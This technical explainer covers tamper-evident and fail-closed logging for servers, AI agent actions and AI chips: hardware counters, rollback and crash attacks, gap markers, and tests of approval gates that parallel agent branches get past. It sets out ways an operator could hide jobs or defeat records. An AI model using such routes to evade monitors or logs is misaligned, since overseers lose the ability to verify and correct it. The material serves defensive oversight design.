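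A missing log entry can be a commission fault or an omission fault. If an owner signs a receipt for job 7 and later signs a head that leaves the job out, she has committed a commission fault, because her signatures contradict each other. If she signs no further heads, the customer can point only to her silence. Heartbeats help because an owner who hides a promised entry must either sign a head that incriminates her or visibly stop signing.

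Silence could count as proof of an omission if everyone knew the longest time that a message and its processing can take. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that an omission can then be established in finite time. A dedicated line inside a data centre might come close to guaranteeing such a limit, but the public internet doesn't. A contract can set a deadline that makes any late message a breach, whatever the cause. That may be all an inspector needs, even though the deadline doesn't limit network delays.

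### Who should have to explain a gap?

If a rule treats unexplained silence as innocent, an owner can hide a job by disconnecting the recorder. Treating silence as proof of a hidden job would punish people for power cuts, and anyone able to block a server's connection could get its owner into trouble.

A workable compromise is to treat the gap itself as a breach of the duty to keep records, while leaving open what happened during it. Zhao's auditor handled the lost approval log the same way. The owner should have to explain the gap, because she chose the network connection, could have paid for a second one and can most easily collect evidence, such as a fault report from her network provider. She should also hand over the entries written during the gap, with a consistency proof from the last head before it to the first head after it.

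That proof shows only that the new entries extend the old log. The owner committed to nothing while she was disconnected, so she could have written those entries after the connection came back. A longer gap means readers have to trust her for more of the log.

Rules usually allow some downtime, which an owner can deliberately use to hide activity. A limit of 0.1% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. That is too short to hide a computing job that runs for days, but long enough to copy a valuable file. The allowance should therefore depend on how long the activity of concern takes. Inspectors should also check when the gaps occur, because there is no reason to expect genuine faults to coincide with heavy electricity use.

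The owner needs protection too, because the inspector might lose beats or falsely claim that none arrived. The inspector can sign an acknowledgement of each beat, or the server can send its beats to two separate organisations. If one received every beat, a fault in the other's own connection probably caused its complaint. Some designs avoid much of the argument over blame by automatically stopping the server's work when the beats stop.

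### A recorder can send heartbeats and still miss events

A heartbeat shows that something with the signing key was running and could produce the current head, but not that the recorder is capturing events. If the recorder skips job 7, the next beat will give the correct count of nine entries, though the log should have ten.

This can happen by accident. SWE-agent kept running normally while it dropped 9% of one model's tool calls from its records, and it would have sent every heartbeat on time. The risk is greater if a separate program sends the heartbeats. That program can keep signing the same head long after the recorder has crashed, which makes the log look exactly like an idle server's.

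One partial remedy is for the inspector to submit harmless test jobs at random times and check that they appear under the next head. If a recorder loses 9% of jobs at random, 30 test jobs have a 94% chance of revealing the problem. But most of SWE-agent's losses involved particular kinds of tool call, so it might have recorded every simple test job. The tests therefore have to resemble real work, which also makes it harder for a dishonest owner to recognise them and take special care to record them.

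If the owner can keep her own job away from the recorder without affecting any message that others receive, test jobs won't reveal the omission. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call such faults *non-observable* and prove that no detection method can find them, however many messages the computers exchange. As in Zhao's proof, outsiders receive the same messages, including heartbeats, whether or not the job ran.

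## What does a hardware counter add?

A hardware counter makes rollback detectable. It is a number, stored in a protected chip, that can only increase, so restoring an old copy of the log leaves the counter at its newer value. If the chip also signs each entry together with its number, the owner can't show two inspectors different versions of the log. But the counter covers only events that raise it, so a job that never reaches the recorder leaves no trace in the counter.

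### Restoring an old copy

Suppose the owner copies the server's whole disk after job 6, runs jobs 7 to 10, and then restores the copy. The log, its keys and its running tag all return to the values they had after job 6, so every check that relies on the disk succeeds.

Suppose the recorder also adds one to a counter in a separate chip each time it writes an entry. The counter was at 6 when the owner made the copy and is at 10 when she restores it. The inspector finds six entries and a counter at 10, so four entries are missing. As with a checkpoint, the inspector can't tell from this what they contained or whether the owner removed them deliberately.

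The inspector needs a fresh reading of the counter, because the owner could otherwise show her an old one that the chip signed after job 6. As with heartbeats, she sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the counter's current value.

Comparing totals isn't enough, however, because the owner could restore the copy and then add four invented entries without raising the counter. The log would then have ten entries, matching the counter's value of 10. To prevent this, the chip has to tie each counter value to the contents of one entry.

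### Tying each entry to a number

One way is to keep the log itself in a protected component. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, describe a log of this kind, which they call A2M. The server can add entries, but there is no command for replacing one. It mainly uses three commands:

- *append* adds an entry, gives it the next number and updates a running hash of the log
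- *lookup* returns a signed statement of the entry that has a given number
- *end* returns a signed statement of the last entry, which includes a random number from whoever asked

If the owner shows the inspector a log that stops at job 8, the inspector can send a random number and demand the answer to *end*, which gives job 10 as the last entry. The server may skip entry numbers or delete old entries to save space, but *lookup* then reports those entries as skipped or forgotten, so the owner can't pretend that their numbers never existed.

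Protected memory is scarce, and a long log needs a lot of it. Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, showed that a counter and a signing key are enough. Their device, a "trusted incrementer", leaves the log on an ordinary disk. For each entry, the recorder sends the device the entry's hash and the number it wants. The device then does the following:

1. It checks that the requested number is not lower than the counter's current value.
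2. It signs a statement containing its own identity, the counter's identity, the old value, the new value and the hash.
3. It keeps a copy of the statement in a short queue.
4. It sets the counter to the new value and returns the statement.

The statement for job 7 shows that the counter went from 6 to 7. The counter can't return to 6, so the device will never sign another statement for that step, and only one entry can be number 7. The owner could ask the device to jump from 6 to 8, but the statement would show both values and reveal the jump.

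To check a log, the inspector confirms that each statement starts at the value where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the counter's current value. She gets the current value by asking for a statement that has the same old and new values and contains her random number in place of the hash.

| What the owner does | Steps in the signed statements | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
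| Keeps the full log | 0→1 and so on to 9→10 | No gap, and the counter is at 10 |
| Deletes job 7 | …5→6, 7→8… | A gap between 6 and 7 |
| Deletes jobs 9 and 10 | …6→7, 7→8 | The counter is at 10, not 8 |
| Restores the copy made after job 6, then runs four other jobs | …5→6, 10→11… | A gap between 6 and 10 |
| Never records job 7 | 0→1 and so on to 8→9 | No gap, and the counter is at 9 |

The device also prevents forks, because the owner can't obtain statements for a second version of the log. Each inspector can therefore check her copy alone, whereas with ordinary signed heads two inspectors have to compare their copies or rely on witnesses to discover that they saw different logs. Levin and colleagues added TrInc to PeerReview, the system in which computers audit one another. Witnesses no longer had to forward signed heads to other computers' witnesses, so the extra traffic grew in proportion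 to the number of witnesses per computer rather than to its square.

An owner might try to start again with a new counter. The device gives each counter an identity it never reuses, so the second counter can't pass for the first. She could also buy a second device, but it would have a different identity and key. The inspector therefore has to know from the start which device and counter belong to the server.

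It would be hard to build anything much simpler than a hardware counter for this job. A device that must sign n different statements, and never two for the same step, has to be in a different internal state each time. That takes at least log₂(n) bits of memory, or 20 bits for a million entries, which is about what a counter uses.

### Should the counter or the entry come first?

The recorder has to raise the counter and save the entry, and the power can fail between the two steps.

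If the recorder raises the counter first, a crash can leave the counter at 10 with only nine entries on the disk. The inspector would see the same thing if the owner had deleted job 10. A recorder that requires an exact match could never restart after such a crash, because nothing on the disk can match the counter. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, describes this problem for any protected program that keeps its state on an ordinary disk.

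If the recorder saves the entry before it advances the counter, a crash between the two steps can leave ten entries and the counter at 9. An owner can cause this by cutting the power just after the recorder saves job 10. She then restores the disk to its state after job 9, which matches the counter, and has the recorder enter a harmless job as number 10. Two valid versions of entry 10 now exist, and she can choose which one to show.

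Allowing a difference of one would let honest servers recover from crashes, but the owner could then cause a crash whenever she wanted to drop an entry.

Memoir solves this by replacing the simple count with the head of a hash chain over every request so far. On the ten-job server, each request is the details of a job that the recorder must log, and h_10 is the head after job 10. For job 10, the steps are:

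1. Ordinary software saves the recorder's current state and the details of job 10 to disk.
2. The recorder computes h_10 and stores it in protected memory, replacing h_9.
3. The recorder writes the entry and returns its new state, which the ordinary software saves.

If the power fails after step 2, the disk still holds the old state and the details of job 10. The recorder hashes them together on restart, finds that the result equals h_10, and processes job 10 again. If the owner substitutes another job, the hash doesn't match and the recorder rejects it. The server can therefore recover from the crash without letting a dishonest owner replace the job she had already submitted.

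This works only if the recorder produces the same entry both times, so the saved details must include anything that could change between the two attempts, such as the time. If the recorder needs random numbers, it generates them from a saved starting value.

Parno and colleagues explain why the protected memory has to change before the program does its work. If a program that limits password guesses updated the memory last, an attacker might work out from a slow response that a guess was wrong, and cut the power before the program counted it. A computer-checked proof of 5,816 steps supports the safety of their design.

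*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) lists three conditions that any solution must meet. First, an attacker must not be able to pass off an old state as the current one. Second, once the program has accepted an input, it must continue with that input or never advance. Third, a power cut must never leave the system permanently unable to resume. Under the second condition, the owner of the ten-job server can still keep job 10 out of the log by switching the server off after the recorder accepts the job and never supplying its details again. But the recorder then can't log an eleventh job.

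Ariadne needs to change only one bit of non-volatile memory per update, the theoretical minimum. An ordinary binary counter often changes more. Going from 7 to 8 turns 0111 into 1000, which changes four bits. A Gray code orders the values so that each step changes only one bit, starting with 000, 001, 011, 010.

TrInc handles crashes with its queue of recent statements. If the power fails before a statement reaches the disk, the recorder can retrieve it from the device. A queue of perhaps ten statements also lets the recorder request several before saving the first. Since the device keeps only hashes, the recorder must save each entry before requesting a statement.

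The device can also lose power after queuing a statement but before raising the counter. When it restarts, it deletes any queued statement numbered above the counter's current value. Without this step, an owner who timed the power loss exactly could collect two statements for the same number.

### Slow chips and limited writes

The best-known hardware for this purpose is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many personal computers. Its specification requires at least four counters, but Parno and colleagues point out that the chip has to support only one increment every five seconds. The chip also has protected memory that keeps its contents without power, but most TPMs offered only 1,280 bytes of it, and each write took between 34 and 82 milliseconds. The memory should last for about 100,000 writes, so a recorder that wrote to it every second would wear it out in less than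 28 hours.

These limits hardly matter on a server that runs ten jobs a day, where 100,000 writes would last 27 years, but they rule out a separate write for each entry on a server that logs hundreds of events a second.

Levin and colleagues had similar trouble when they built their device on a commercial smartcard. Raising the counter and signing the statement took 230 milliseconds with a public-key signature, or about four entries a second, and 129 milliseconds with a secret key shared among the devices. An ordinary PC produced a public-key signature in under 9 milliseconds. The researchers say the smartcard was slow because manufacturers design such hardware for a few operations when a machine starts up, while TrInc needs it continuously.

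They also built A2M on the same kind of card, which shows what it costs to keep the log inside the protected part.

| Operation | TrInc | A2M |
|---|---|---|
| Add an entry | 188 ms | 552 ms |
| Read an existing entry | 0.012 ms | 304 ms |
| Confirm the last entry | 162 ms | 294 ms |

Reading is fast with TrInc because the recorder gets the entry and its signed statement from the ordinary disk without contacting the card. Chun and colleagues tested A2M only in software, so their results don't include the delays of a protected chip.

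A version of Memoir reduces wear on the TPM's lasting memory by keeping its running hash in one of the chip's registers. A program can update the register only by hashing new data into the old value. The register resets to zero when the computer restarts, so Memoir copies the hash to lasting memory just before shutdown. This takes two writes each time the computer starts, and the researchers estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years at that rate. This version also saves 17 of the 76 milliseconds that the basic version adds to each request.

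This design requires a backup power supply, so that the server has time to copy the hash during a power cut. If the owner disconnects the supply and switches the server off, a marker in non-volatile memory shows that the hash wasn't copied, and the protected program rejects its old state. This prevents her from rolling the log back, but the program also rejects its old state when an honest owner's backup supply fails during a power cut.

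### One increment for many entries

Another way to reduce the load is to increment the counter once per block of entries. *SGX-Log*, by Karande, Bauman and colleagues, does this in a log server for ordinary system messages. The server uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that protects a region of memory, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

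SGX-Log collects a block of up to 100 messages in the enclave and computes a tag for each message. It then *seals* the block, encrypting it with a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can obtain, and saves it to disk. Each block takes its number from a hardware counter, which SGX-Log increments after saving the block. SGX-Log also seals the key for the next block together with that block's number. If an intruder replaces the sealed key with an older one, its number won't match the counter and SGX-Log reports a rollback.

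In tests with messages from six common programs, SGX-Log took 4.84% longer to record messages and 6.29% longer to read them than the same server without SGX. But the researchers simulated the counter in software, with no delay. They argue that a real counter would add no noticeable delay if each increment took less than 200 milliseconds, which is roughly how long their server needed to process 50 messages. Intel later removed the counter service from its SGX software for Linux, so a similar system built today would need another source of counter values.

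Larger blocks mean fewer increments but leave more recent entries unprotected. A counter that can rise once every five seconds supports 20 entries a second with blocks of 100. If someone cuts the power before SGX-Log seals a block, every entry in that block is lost before the counter increases. SGX-Log keeps a sealed flag to detect that the last shutdown was unplanned, but the flag can't show how many entries were lost or what they contained.

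SGX-Log saves each block before it raises the counter, so an intruder who cuts the power between the two steps may be able to restore the previous key and create a second block with the same number. SGX-Log could prevent this by using Memoir's method and committing to each block's contents before saving it, but the protected memory would then have to hold a hash as well as a number.

### Counters on other machines

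Several computers can avoid slow chips by keeping counters for one another. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes how a group of machines with SGX processors does this. When a program on one machine changes its state, the other machines store the new counter value. After a restart, the program can retrieve the latest value from them and reject any older state.

Matetic's slides on *ROTE* (2017) describe a bank account that holds 200. A customer sends 200, restarts the banking program with its old state, and sends another 100 that she no longer has. An attacker can also create a fork by starting two copies of a program from the same state and giving each different instructions. ROTE protects against both attacks. According to the slides, it adds only 1 to 2 milliseconds to each update on a fast local network.

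To defeat ROTE, an attacker must reset every participating machine to its initial state. That would be difficult for an intruder who controls one server but much easier for an owner who controls all of them, so an inspector should want at least some of the machines to belong to someone else. The machines would then resemble the witnesses that sign checkpoints, except that each machine's processor also limits what its owner can make it sign.

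Nimble, a 2023 design for cloud services, keeps the entries in ordinary cloud storage and only the latest head of each log in a group of protected programs. A majority of the group must sign each new head, so a fork would require at least one member to sign two conflicting heads, as with witnesses. Nimble also has a procedure for replacing failed members, since a log that runs for years will outlast some of the machines that protect it.

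In recent systems, the counter is a replaceable part. *CRISP* (2024) protects files on an ordinary disk against rollback and can take its counter values from ROTE or other services. It notes that earlier protected file systems for SGX stored their checking data on the same disk as the files, so an attacker could restore old copies of both together. It also warns that relying on a trusted party across a network can slow a program considerably. ROTE's delay of 1 to 2 milliseconds would be much longer if the machines were in different countries, a drawback for an inspector who wants them to have different owners.

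*TNIC*, a 2025 design, builds protection against contradictory messages into a network card. Its designers formally verified the small protected part of the card. Because the protection doesn't depend on the server's main processor, it can work in a data centre with processors from several manufacturers. Like TrInc, it prevents a machine from sending contradictory messages, but the machine can still leave out a job by sending no message about it.

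### What the counter guarantees

Suppose the inspector knows which device belongs to the server, and the device works as designed. If she finds an unbroken series of signed steps from 0 to c, and the device has just confirmed that its counter is at c, the log contains the entry for each of the c increments, unchanged and in order. No other version of those entries can have valid signatures from that counter. If the owner used a single increment for a block of entries, the same guarantee applies to the block.

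Two counter readings of 9 show that the recorder registered nothing in between, just as two heartbeats with the same entry count would. The counter doesn't record when each increment happened, but a fresh reading that includes the inspector's random number proves that every increment up to that value happened before the reading arrived. The counter also doesn't show whether an entry is true.

The meaning of a counter increment depends on the system's rules. Levin and colleagues show this with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people exchange pieces of a file and some gain an advantage by hiding pieces they have. Suppose each participant uses the device to sign a list of her pieces, with the counter equal to the length of the list. Mallory receives piece *a* from Alice and signs a list containing only *a*, with the counter at 1. She then receives *b* from Bob and *c* from Charlie,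 and sends them both a signed list containing only *b* and *c*, with the counter at 2. She has received three pieces, but neither Bob nor Charlie can tell that she has left out *a*.

The remedy is to make each statement also name the piece that Mallory has just received. Bob then expects a statement that names *b* and Charlie expects one that names *c*, so Mallory must increment the counter separately for each. In an experiment with 23 downloaders, the one that hid pieces took 27% longer than the others did on average, because they stopped sending to it until it reported the pieces it had.

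On the ten-job server, a customer should likewise insist on a signed statement that names her own job, because the owner could give two customers the same statement that the server has run nine jobs so far. Like a receipt, a job-specific statement doesn't help with jobs the owner runs for herself.

These guarantees depend on the protected hardware. Chun and colleagues compared five places to put the trusted part, including a separate program, a virtual machine and a dedicated chip. All five can protect an honest owner against an intruder who attacks the server's software. Only a separately run trusted service or tamper-resistant hardware can also withstand a dishonest owner, who could otherwise modify the trusted part itself. The inspector then has to trust whoever runs the service or makes the chip, since a manufacturer that kept a copy of the signing key could produce a second set of statements.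 Since 2025, researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server, which a dishonest owner has, can defeat the protections of several widely used secure processors with inexpensive equipment.

Even a perfect chip can protect only the messages that reach it. Karande and colleagues assume that programs send SGX-Log valid messages, and they don't defend the channel from the operating system to the enclave. An intruder can remove a message from that channel without defeating the counter, because the message never reaches SGX-Log. To rule this out, the server would have to be unable to start a job until the recorder had logged it and incremented the counter.

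## What happens when a system refuses to act unless it can record?

Such a system stops working whenever its recorder fails. In return, if every job has to go through the recorder, no job can start without an entry in the log. The entry proves only that the server had permission to start the job, because a crash can still happen after the entry is written and before the job starts.

### Write first, then act

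With fail-closed recording on the ten-job server, the recorder writes the entry for job 7, waits until the entry is safely on disk, and only then lets the job start. If the write fails, the job doesn't start.

The wait matters because operating systems hold recent writes in memory and report them as finished before they reach the disk. To guarantee that a write is on disk, a program has to request a *flush*, which forces the data there, and wait for the flush to finish.

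| Order of steps | What a badly timed crash can leave |
|---|---|
| Run the job, then record it | A job with no entry |
| Record the job in memory, run it, then write the entry to disk | A job with no entry |
| Write the entry to disk, then run the job | An entry for a job that never ran |

Only the last order rules out an unrecorded job. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no design can avoid this choice. If a system lets a caller proceed before writing anything to disk, an immediate crash can erase the only evidence, and no queue, background task or cryptographic proof can recover it.

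Beshane's prototype checks requests to an AI system against a policy and sends the caller a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt states whether the record had reached the disk when the prototype signed it. If a write fails, the prototype stops, because skipping the failed entry would leave a gap in the numbering. The receipt is false if the disk reports that it has flushed the record before it has done so.

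### Testing the rule with broken databases

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Animesh Shaw tested whether the rule still holds when parts of a system called Oathpost fail. Oathpost includes a decision service for AI agents. Before an agent uses a tool, for example to issue a refund, client software requests permission from the service. The service checks the organisation's policy, adds its decision to a hash chain in a database, waits for the flush, and then returns the decision. If it can't complete these steps, it returns an error instead.

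Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

- Every decision that a client received has exactly one entry, with the same outcome.
- No request has more than one decision entry.
- Every decision entry belongs to a request that a client really sent.
- The chain verifies and its numbering has no gaps.
- A client set to fail closed runs a call only after the service has recorded permission for it. For a client set to fail open, every call that runs leaves a decision entry or a gap marker.

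Nobody can check all of this from the chain alone, so the client kept its own record of each request and answer. After each run, a separate program compared that record with the chain.

The 13 kinds of fault included a crashed or frozen database, a broken network connection, a full disk and a crash of the decision service. Shaw ran each fault five times and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, and most faults lasted 20 seconds.

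| What the client received | Requests |
|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 |
| A refusal | 29,166 |
| No answer | 1,668 |
| Total | 155,946 |

Every decision that a client received was in the chain. The comparison also found no duplicates and no entries without a request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

To show that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw repeated the database crash with a setting that makes the database report each entry as saved before writing it to disk. Over five runs, the crashes erased the entries for 7 decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run. All five chains still verified because the lost entries were the newest ones. The service had followed the same steps as before, so recording a decision before sending it protects the record only if the entry has reached the disk.

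None of the 125,112 decisions was missing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because entries are at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around a fault and Shaw caused most faults only five times. The test would probably have exposed a weakness as common as the delayed writes, but it could have missed a rare one.

### A recorded job may never have run

The faults also produced entries for decisions that reached the client too late or not at all. In 287 cases, the service recorded a decision but the client received no answer. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those delivered, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's client software would have stopped waiting. In one other case, the service recorded permission but sent the client a refusal.

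The same could happen on the ten-job server if the connection fails after the recorder saves permission for job 7 but before the permission reaches the program that starts jobs. Job 7 then has an entry but never runs. No ordering of the steps can prevent this, because the recorder can't save an entry and notify another program over an unreliable connection in one indivisible step.

An inspector who reads every entry as a completed job will therefore count too many jobs. A dishonest owner could also exploit the ambiguity by running job 7 and then claiming that the permission went unused.

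A second entry, written when the job ends, would help, but writing it can fail after the action has happened, when it is too late to refuse. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that carries out AI agents' actions and marks each action as finished only after saving evidence of it. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved, on both Windows and Linux.

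Querying the system the agent acted on helps establish what happened. Without this query, Xu's software could not determine what had happened in any of 100 trials where it crashed just after the action. With the query, it recovered in all 300 recovery trials. For job 7, the recorder could check with whoever was due to receive the results.

Trying again is risky because the action may already have taken place. In 117 of 200 trials by Xu that combined a crash with a repeated request, simpler versions of the software carried out the action twice. The full version never did, because it gave each action a fixed identifier and the target system recognised the repeat.

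### The cost of waiting for the disk

At low load, Oathpost spent about 45% of its server time per decision writing the entry. Across five repetitions, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) with 99% of answers arriving within half a second.

The limit comes from the hash chain. Each entry needs the hash of the one before it, so the service locks the chain while it adds an entry, and other entries have to wait. Shaw estimates that each entry held the lock for about 13 milliseconds. The flush took only about 2.5 milliseconds, messages between the service and its database took perhaps 4.5, and preparing the entry probably accounts for most of the rest. When Shaw delayed each exchange with the database by 100 milliseconds, the rate fell to about one decision a second.

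Different customers have separate chains and don't wait for one another. Four customers, each with their own copy of the service, together got about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer did.

Beshane measured the cost of the flush more directly, using a prototype that writes to files on one computer. These are the results with four worker threads:

| What the prototype did | Median delay | Requests per second |
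|---|---|---|
| Checked the policy only | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Also signed a record and wrote it to memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Also waited for a flush | 16 ms | about 242 |

The prototype ran more than 100 times slower when it waited for the disk than when it wrote to memory. Extra workers didn't help, because they all had to wait for the same log. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight.

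*Group commit* can recover much of this speed by letting many entries share one flush. If a flush takes 4 milliseconds, a server can start 250 jobs a second when each job needs its own flush, and 12,500 when 50 waiting jobs share each one. A job that arrives just after a flush has begun must wait for that flush and the next, about 8 milliseconds in total.

The guarantee still holds because each job waits until its own entry is on disk. A crash before the shared flush can erase 50 entries, but none of the corresponding jobs will have started. The method helps only when many requests arrive close together.

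Durable recording needn't be slow. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that uses group commit and holds back AI agents' payments and other actions until it has recorded the decisions behind them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes a gate that durably admits about 12,000 agent actions a second.

Oathpost would gain much less from group commit alone. Removing the wait for the flush raised the limit for one chain by about a quarter, from 77 to 96 entries a second. To go much faster, Oathpost would also have to exchange fewer messages with its database while it holds the lock. Shaw proposes both changes but has not tested either.

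### What the refusal depends on

All of Shaw's components ran on one laptop, so the speeds may differ greatly elsewhere. The tests stopped the database program but never cut the machine's power. Shaw also assumed that every call goes through the decision service and that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could have deleted the newest entries, since up to several hundred at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint.

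The software that asks for permission must also obey the answer. In Oathpost, the client decides what to do when the service doesn't respond, and by default it lets the call run. An organisation that wants the call blocked has to switch on fail-closed behaviour. In the stronger of Arslan's two arrangements, Janus sits between the agent and its tools and holds the action itself. In the weaker one, the agent's own software performs the action after getting permission, so it could ignore a refusal.

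Software may fail to wait for a record even when it isn't malicious. Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building AI agents, five of which can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the work, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding. In tests with real AI models and unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan studied approvals, but a framework that pauses for a log entry could fail in the same way. Khan proposes putting the gate outside the framework and requiring every action to pass through it.

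The entry must also describe the action that follows. Arslan found a flaw in Janus that let an approval given for one proposal count for another, so a person's approval of a payment of 100 could release one of 1,000,000. The log was intact, and Janus had passed its own audit. Arslan's first fix could still be bypassed in five ways. An approval should therefore be tied to the exact amount and recipient, and the gate should check both again just before releasing the payment.

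A gate can't correct false information it receives. In Arslan's main test, an AI model approved six loans above a lender's limit. An ordinary agent paid all six, while Janus refused them because the declared amounts exceeded the limit. In other runs, Janus paid several loans because the declared amounts were lower than those in the applications.

### Should a failed log stop the work?

People who favour failing closed worry most about actions that nobody can later explain. If an agent can issue refunds while its log is down, an attacker has a reason to break the log first. Failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. Shaw cites a company's gateway for AI traffic, which was designed so that logging "fails open". Its first background queue for audit records silently lost data in production.

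Others worry more about outages. NovaFabric, a recorder for AI agents, follows the principle that recording "must never stall or fail the agent", as Arslan quotes it. If agents can't act without recording, one broken database could stop every agent in a company. In a hospital, refusing to act could do more harm than a missing log entry.

Anyone who can generate enough entries to fill the disk can stop the work of everyone who shares it. In Shaw's test with a full disk, the service kept working for a few seconds until it had used the last 512 KB, then refused every request. It recovered within a second once Shaw freed some space. Limiting how many entries each user can create, and reserving space for important entries, makes this attack harder. If the owner lets the system fail open instead, an attacker can fill the disk and then work unrecorded.

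Operating systems have offered this choice for many years. Windows has an optional setting that halts the computer when it can't write to the security log. After the halt, only an administrator can log in until someone resets the setting. Microsoft warns that an attacker could trigger the halt by flooding the log with login events. On Linux, an administrator can have the kernel ignore an audit failure, print a warning or stop the machine. A separate setting controls what happens when the disk is full, with options that include deleting the oldest logs, suspending recording and shutting down.

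Halting after a failure is weaker than recording before each action. Linux holds audit records in a queue before a background program writes them to disk, so a sudden halt can destroy the records of actions that programs have already taken. Halting does, however, prevent a long period of unrecorded work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets each organisation decide whether a system should shut down when logging fails. Its control AU-5, part of a catalogue of security measures that federal agencies use, requires the organisation to alert named staff within a set time of a failure and to choose what else to do. NIST's examples range from overwriting the oldest records to shutting down the system. An optional addition, AU-5(4), requires a full or partial shutdown, or reduced operation, unless another way of logging exists.

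Whether a system should refuse to act when it can't record depends on whether a delay would do more harm than an unrecorded action. A computing job can usually wait an hour for a repair, so the system can refuse it while the log is down. It also makes sense to refuse a payment, because payments are hard to reverse. A request to read a public web page could go ahead.

In Xu's tests, most of the slowdown came from keeping good records rather than from refusing actions, which weakens the speed argument for failing open. A simple version that refused unauthorised actions blocked all 100 of them and was no slower than the fail-open version. The full version, with durable records and recovery, ran at about a seventh of the fail-open speed. An organisation that fails open would also face most of that slowdown if it wanted good records.

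### Gap markers as a compromise

A gap marker lets work continue during an outage without hiding that normal recording stopped. In Oathpost's fail-open setting, a client that gets no answer writes a marker to a file on its own machine, flushes it to disk, runs the call, and delivers the marker to the central log later. Fail-open calls are therefore still recorded before they run, but the record is much simpler. Adding a line to a local file and flushing it took a median of 0.09 milliseconds.

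Shaw tested this with the real client software in 20 runs, 15 of them with a crash of the database, the decision service or a data cache. Among 17,810 calls, no fail-closed call ran without recorded permission, and every fail-open call that ran left a decision entry or a marker. There were 168 markers, and 65 calls had both a marker and a decision entry because the service recorded its decision after the client had given up. Counting markers would therefore overstate the number of unrecorded decisions, and Shaw suggests linking each marker to the decision the client abandoned. The tests did not include a crash of the client itself, which holds the markers until it can deliver them.

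An organisation can block some actions when recording fails and allow others. Tracekit, another system that Shaw describes, sorts an agent's tools into two classes. If the component that signs records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks the tools in one class and lets those in the other run. The signer later adds a signed record of the gap.

Markers differ in how much detail they contain. Oathpost's markers identify each call that ran, so an inspector can investigate the calls individually. A marker written after a crash may record only the length of the gap, as in *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026), a design for collecting evidence of how someone wrote a text. After a crash, its recorder resumes from the last saved checkpoint and adds the duration of the gap to the chain. The verifier then lowers its rating of the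 evidence in proportion to that duration.

Lowering the rating discourages an owner from crashing the recorder on purpose, but a short gap may be all she needs, as with permitted downtime. Rules that accept gap markers therefore need to limit the number and length of gaps and set a reporting deadline like Austria's. For the most dangerous actions, it is safer not to accept markers at all.

### Draft standards and the AI Act

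*Agent Audit Trail* is one of several proposals for AI agents' records at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Its first version, from March 2026, set out a format for hash-chained records but did not say when an agent had to write them, so a log could comply even if the agent wrote every entry after acting. The August revision (Sharif, 2026) requires a high-risk AI system to record the decision to allow an action before it moves money, delegates work to another agent or changes anything outside itself. A further record then gives the outcome. If a crash prevents the agent from writing a record, it must add an entry documenting the gap when it resumes.

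In Sharif's format, the agent labels each record as written before or after the action. A false label breaks the rules, but the hash chain wouldn't expose it, because an agent can write "before" at any time. A timestamp from an outside service can prove the record existed by a certain moment, but an inspector would still need independent evidence of when the action took place.

Other drafts differ on what to do when recording or checking fails. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (2026) requires software that controls high-risk actions to fail closed whenever it is uncertain. According to Shaw, C. P. Liu and Y. Ni write in a November draft that software that only observes an agent should generally fail open. The two positions are compatible if each applies to a different component, but an observer that fails open isn't enough on its own to show that the log is complete.

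Proposals also differ on what to record. IETF's *Decision Records* (2026) covers decisions to allow or deny an action, whereas Sharif's format also covers outcomes. In another draft that Shaw cites, K. Zhang accepts that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

These drafts are individual proposals, not standards, and the IETF has not yet set up a working group on the subject. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session in May to discuss it.

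The European Union's AI Act requires much less than the stricter drafts. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 does not require a system to write an entry before it acts or to stop when it can't, and it doesn't mention hash chains. Separate EU rules for finance require firms to protect logs against tampering and deletion.

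The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. A company could meet the wording of Article 12 with a log that fails open, so a customer or inspector who wants fail-closed recording will probably have to demand it in a contract.

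## Could AI chips be built to stop when logging stops?

In principle they could, but so far such chips exist only as designs. Several designs would stop a chip when its licence runs out, and a few would make each new licence depend on an up-to-date log. This would limit how much work could go unlogged, but it wouldn't show what the work was for.

### Why put the rule in the chip?

Fail-closed recording works only if the software that starts jobs enforces the rule. The server's owner chooses that software, so an owner under inspection can replace it with a version that starts every job, recorded or not.

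The problem is most serious in large AI data centres. Governments may want to check that a company, or another country, is following agreed rules on training AI models. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators. A data centre's owner controls its software, network and building, but usually didn't make the chips. A rule built into the chips could keep working even if the owner changed the software.

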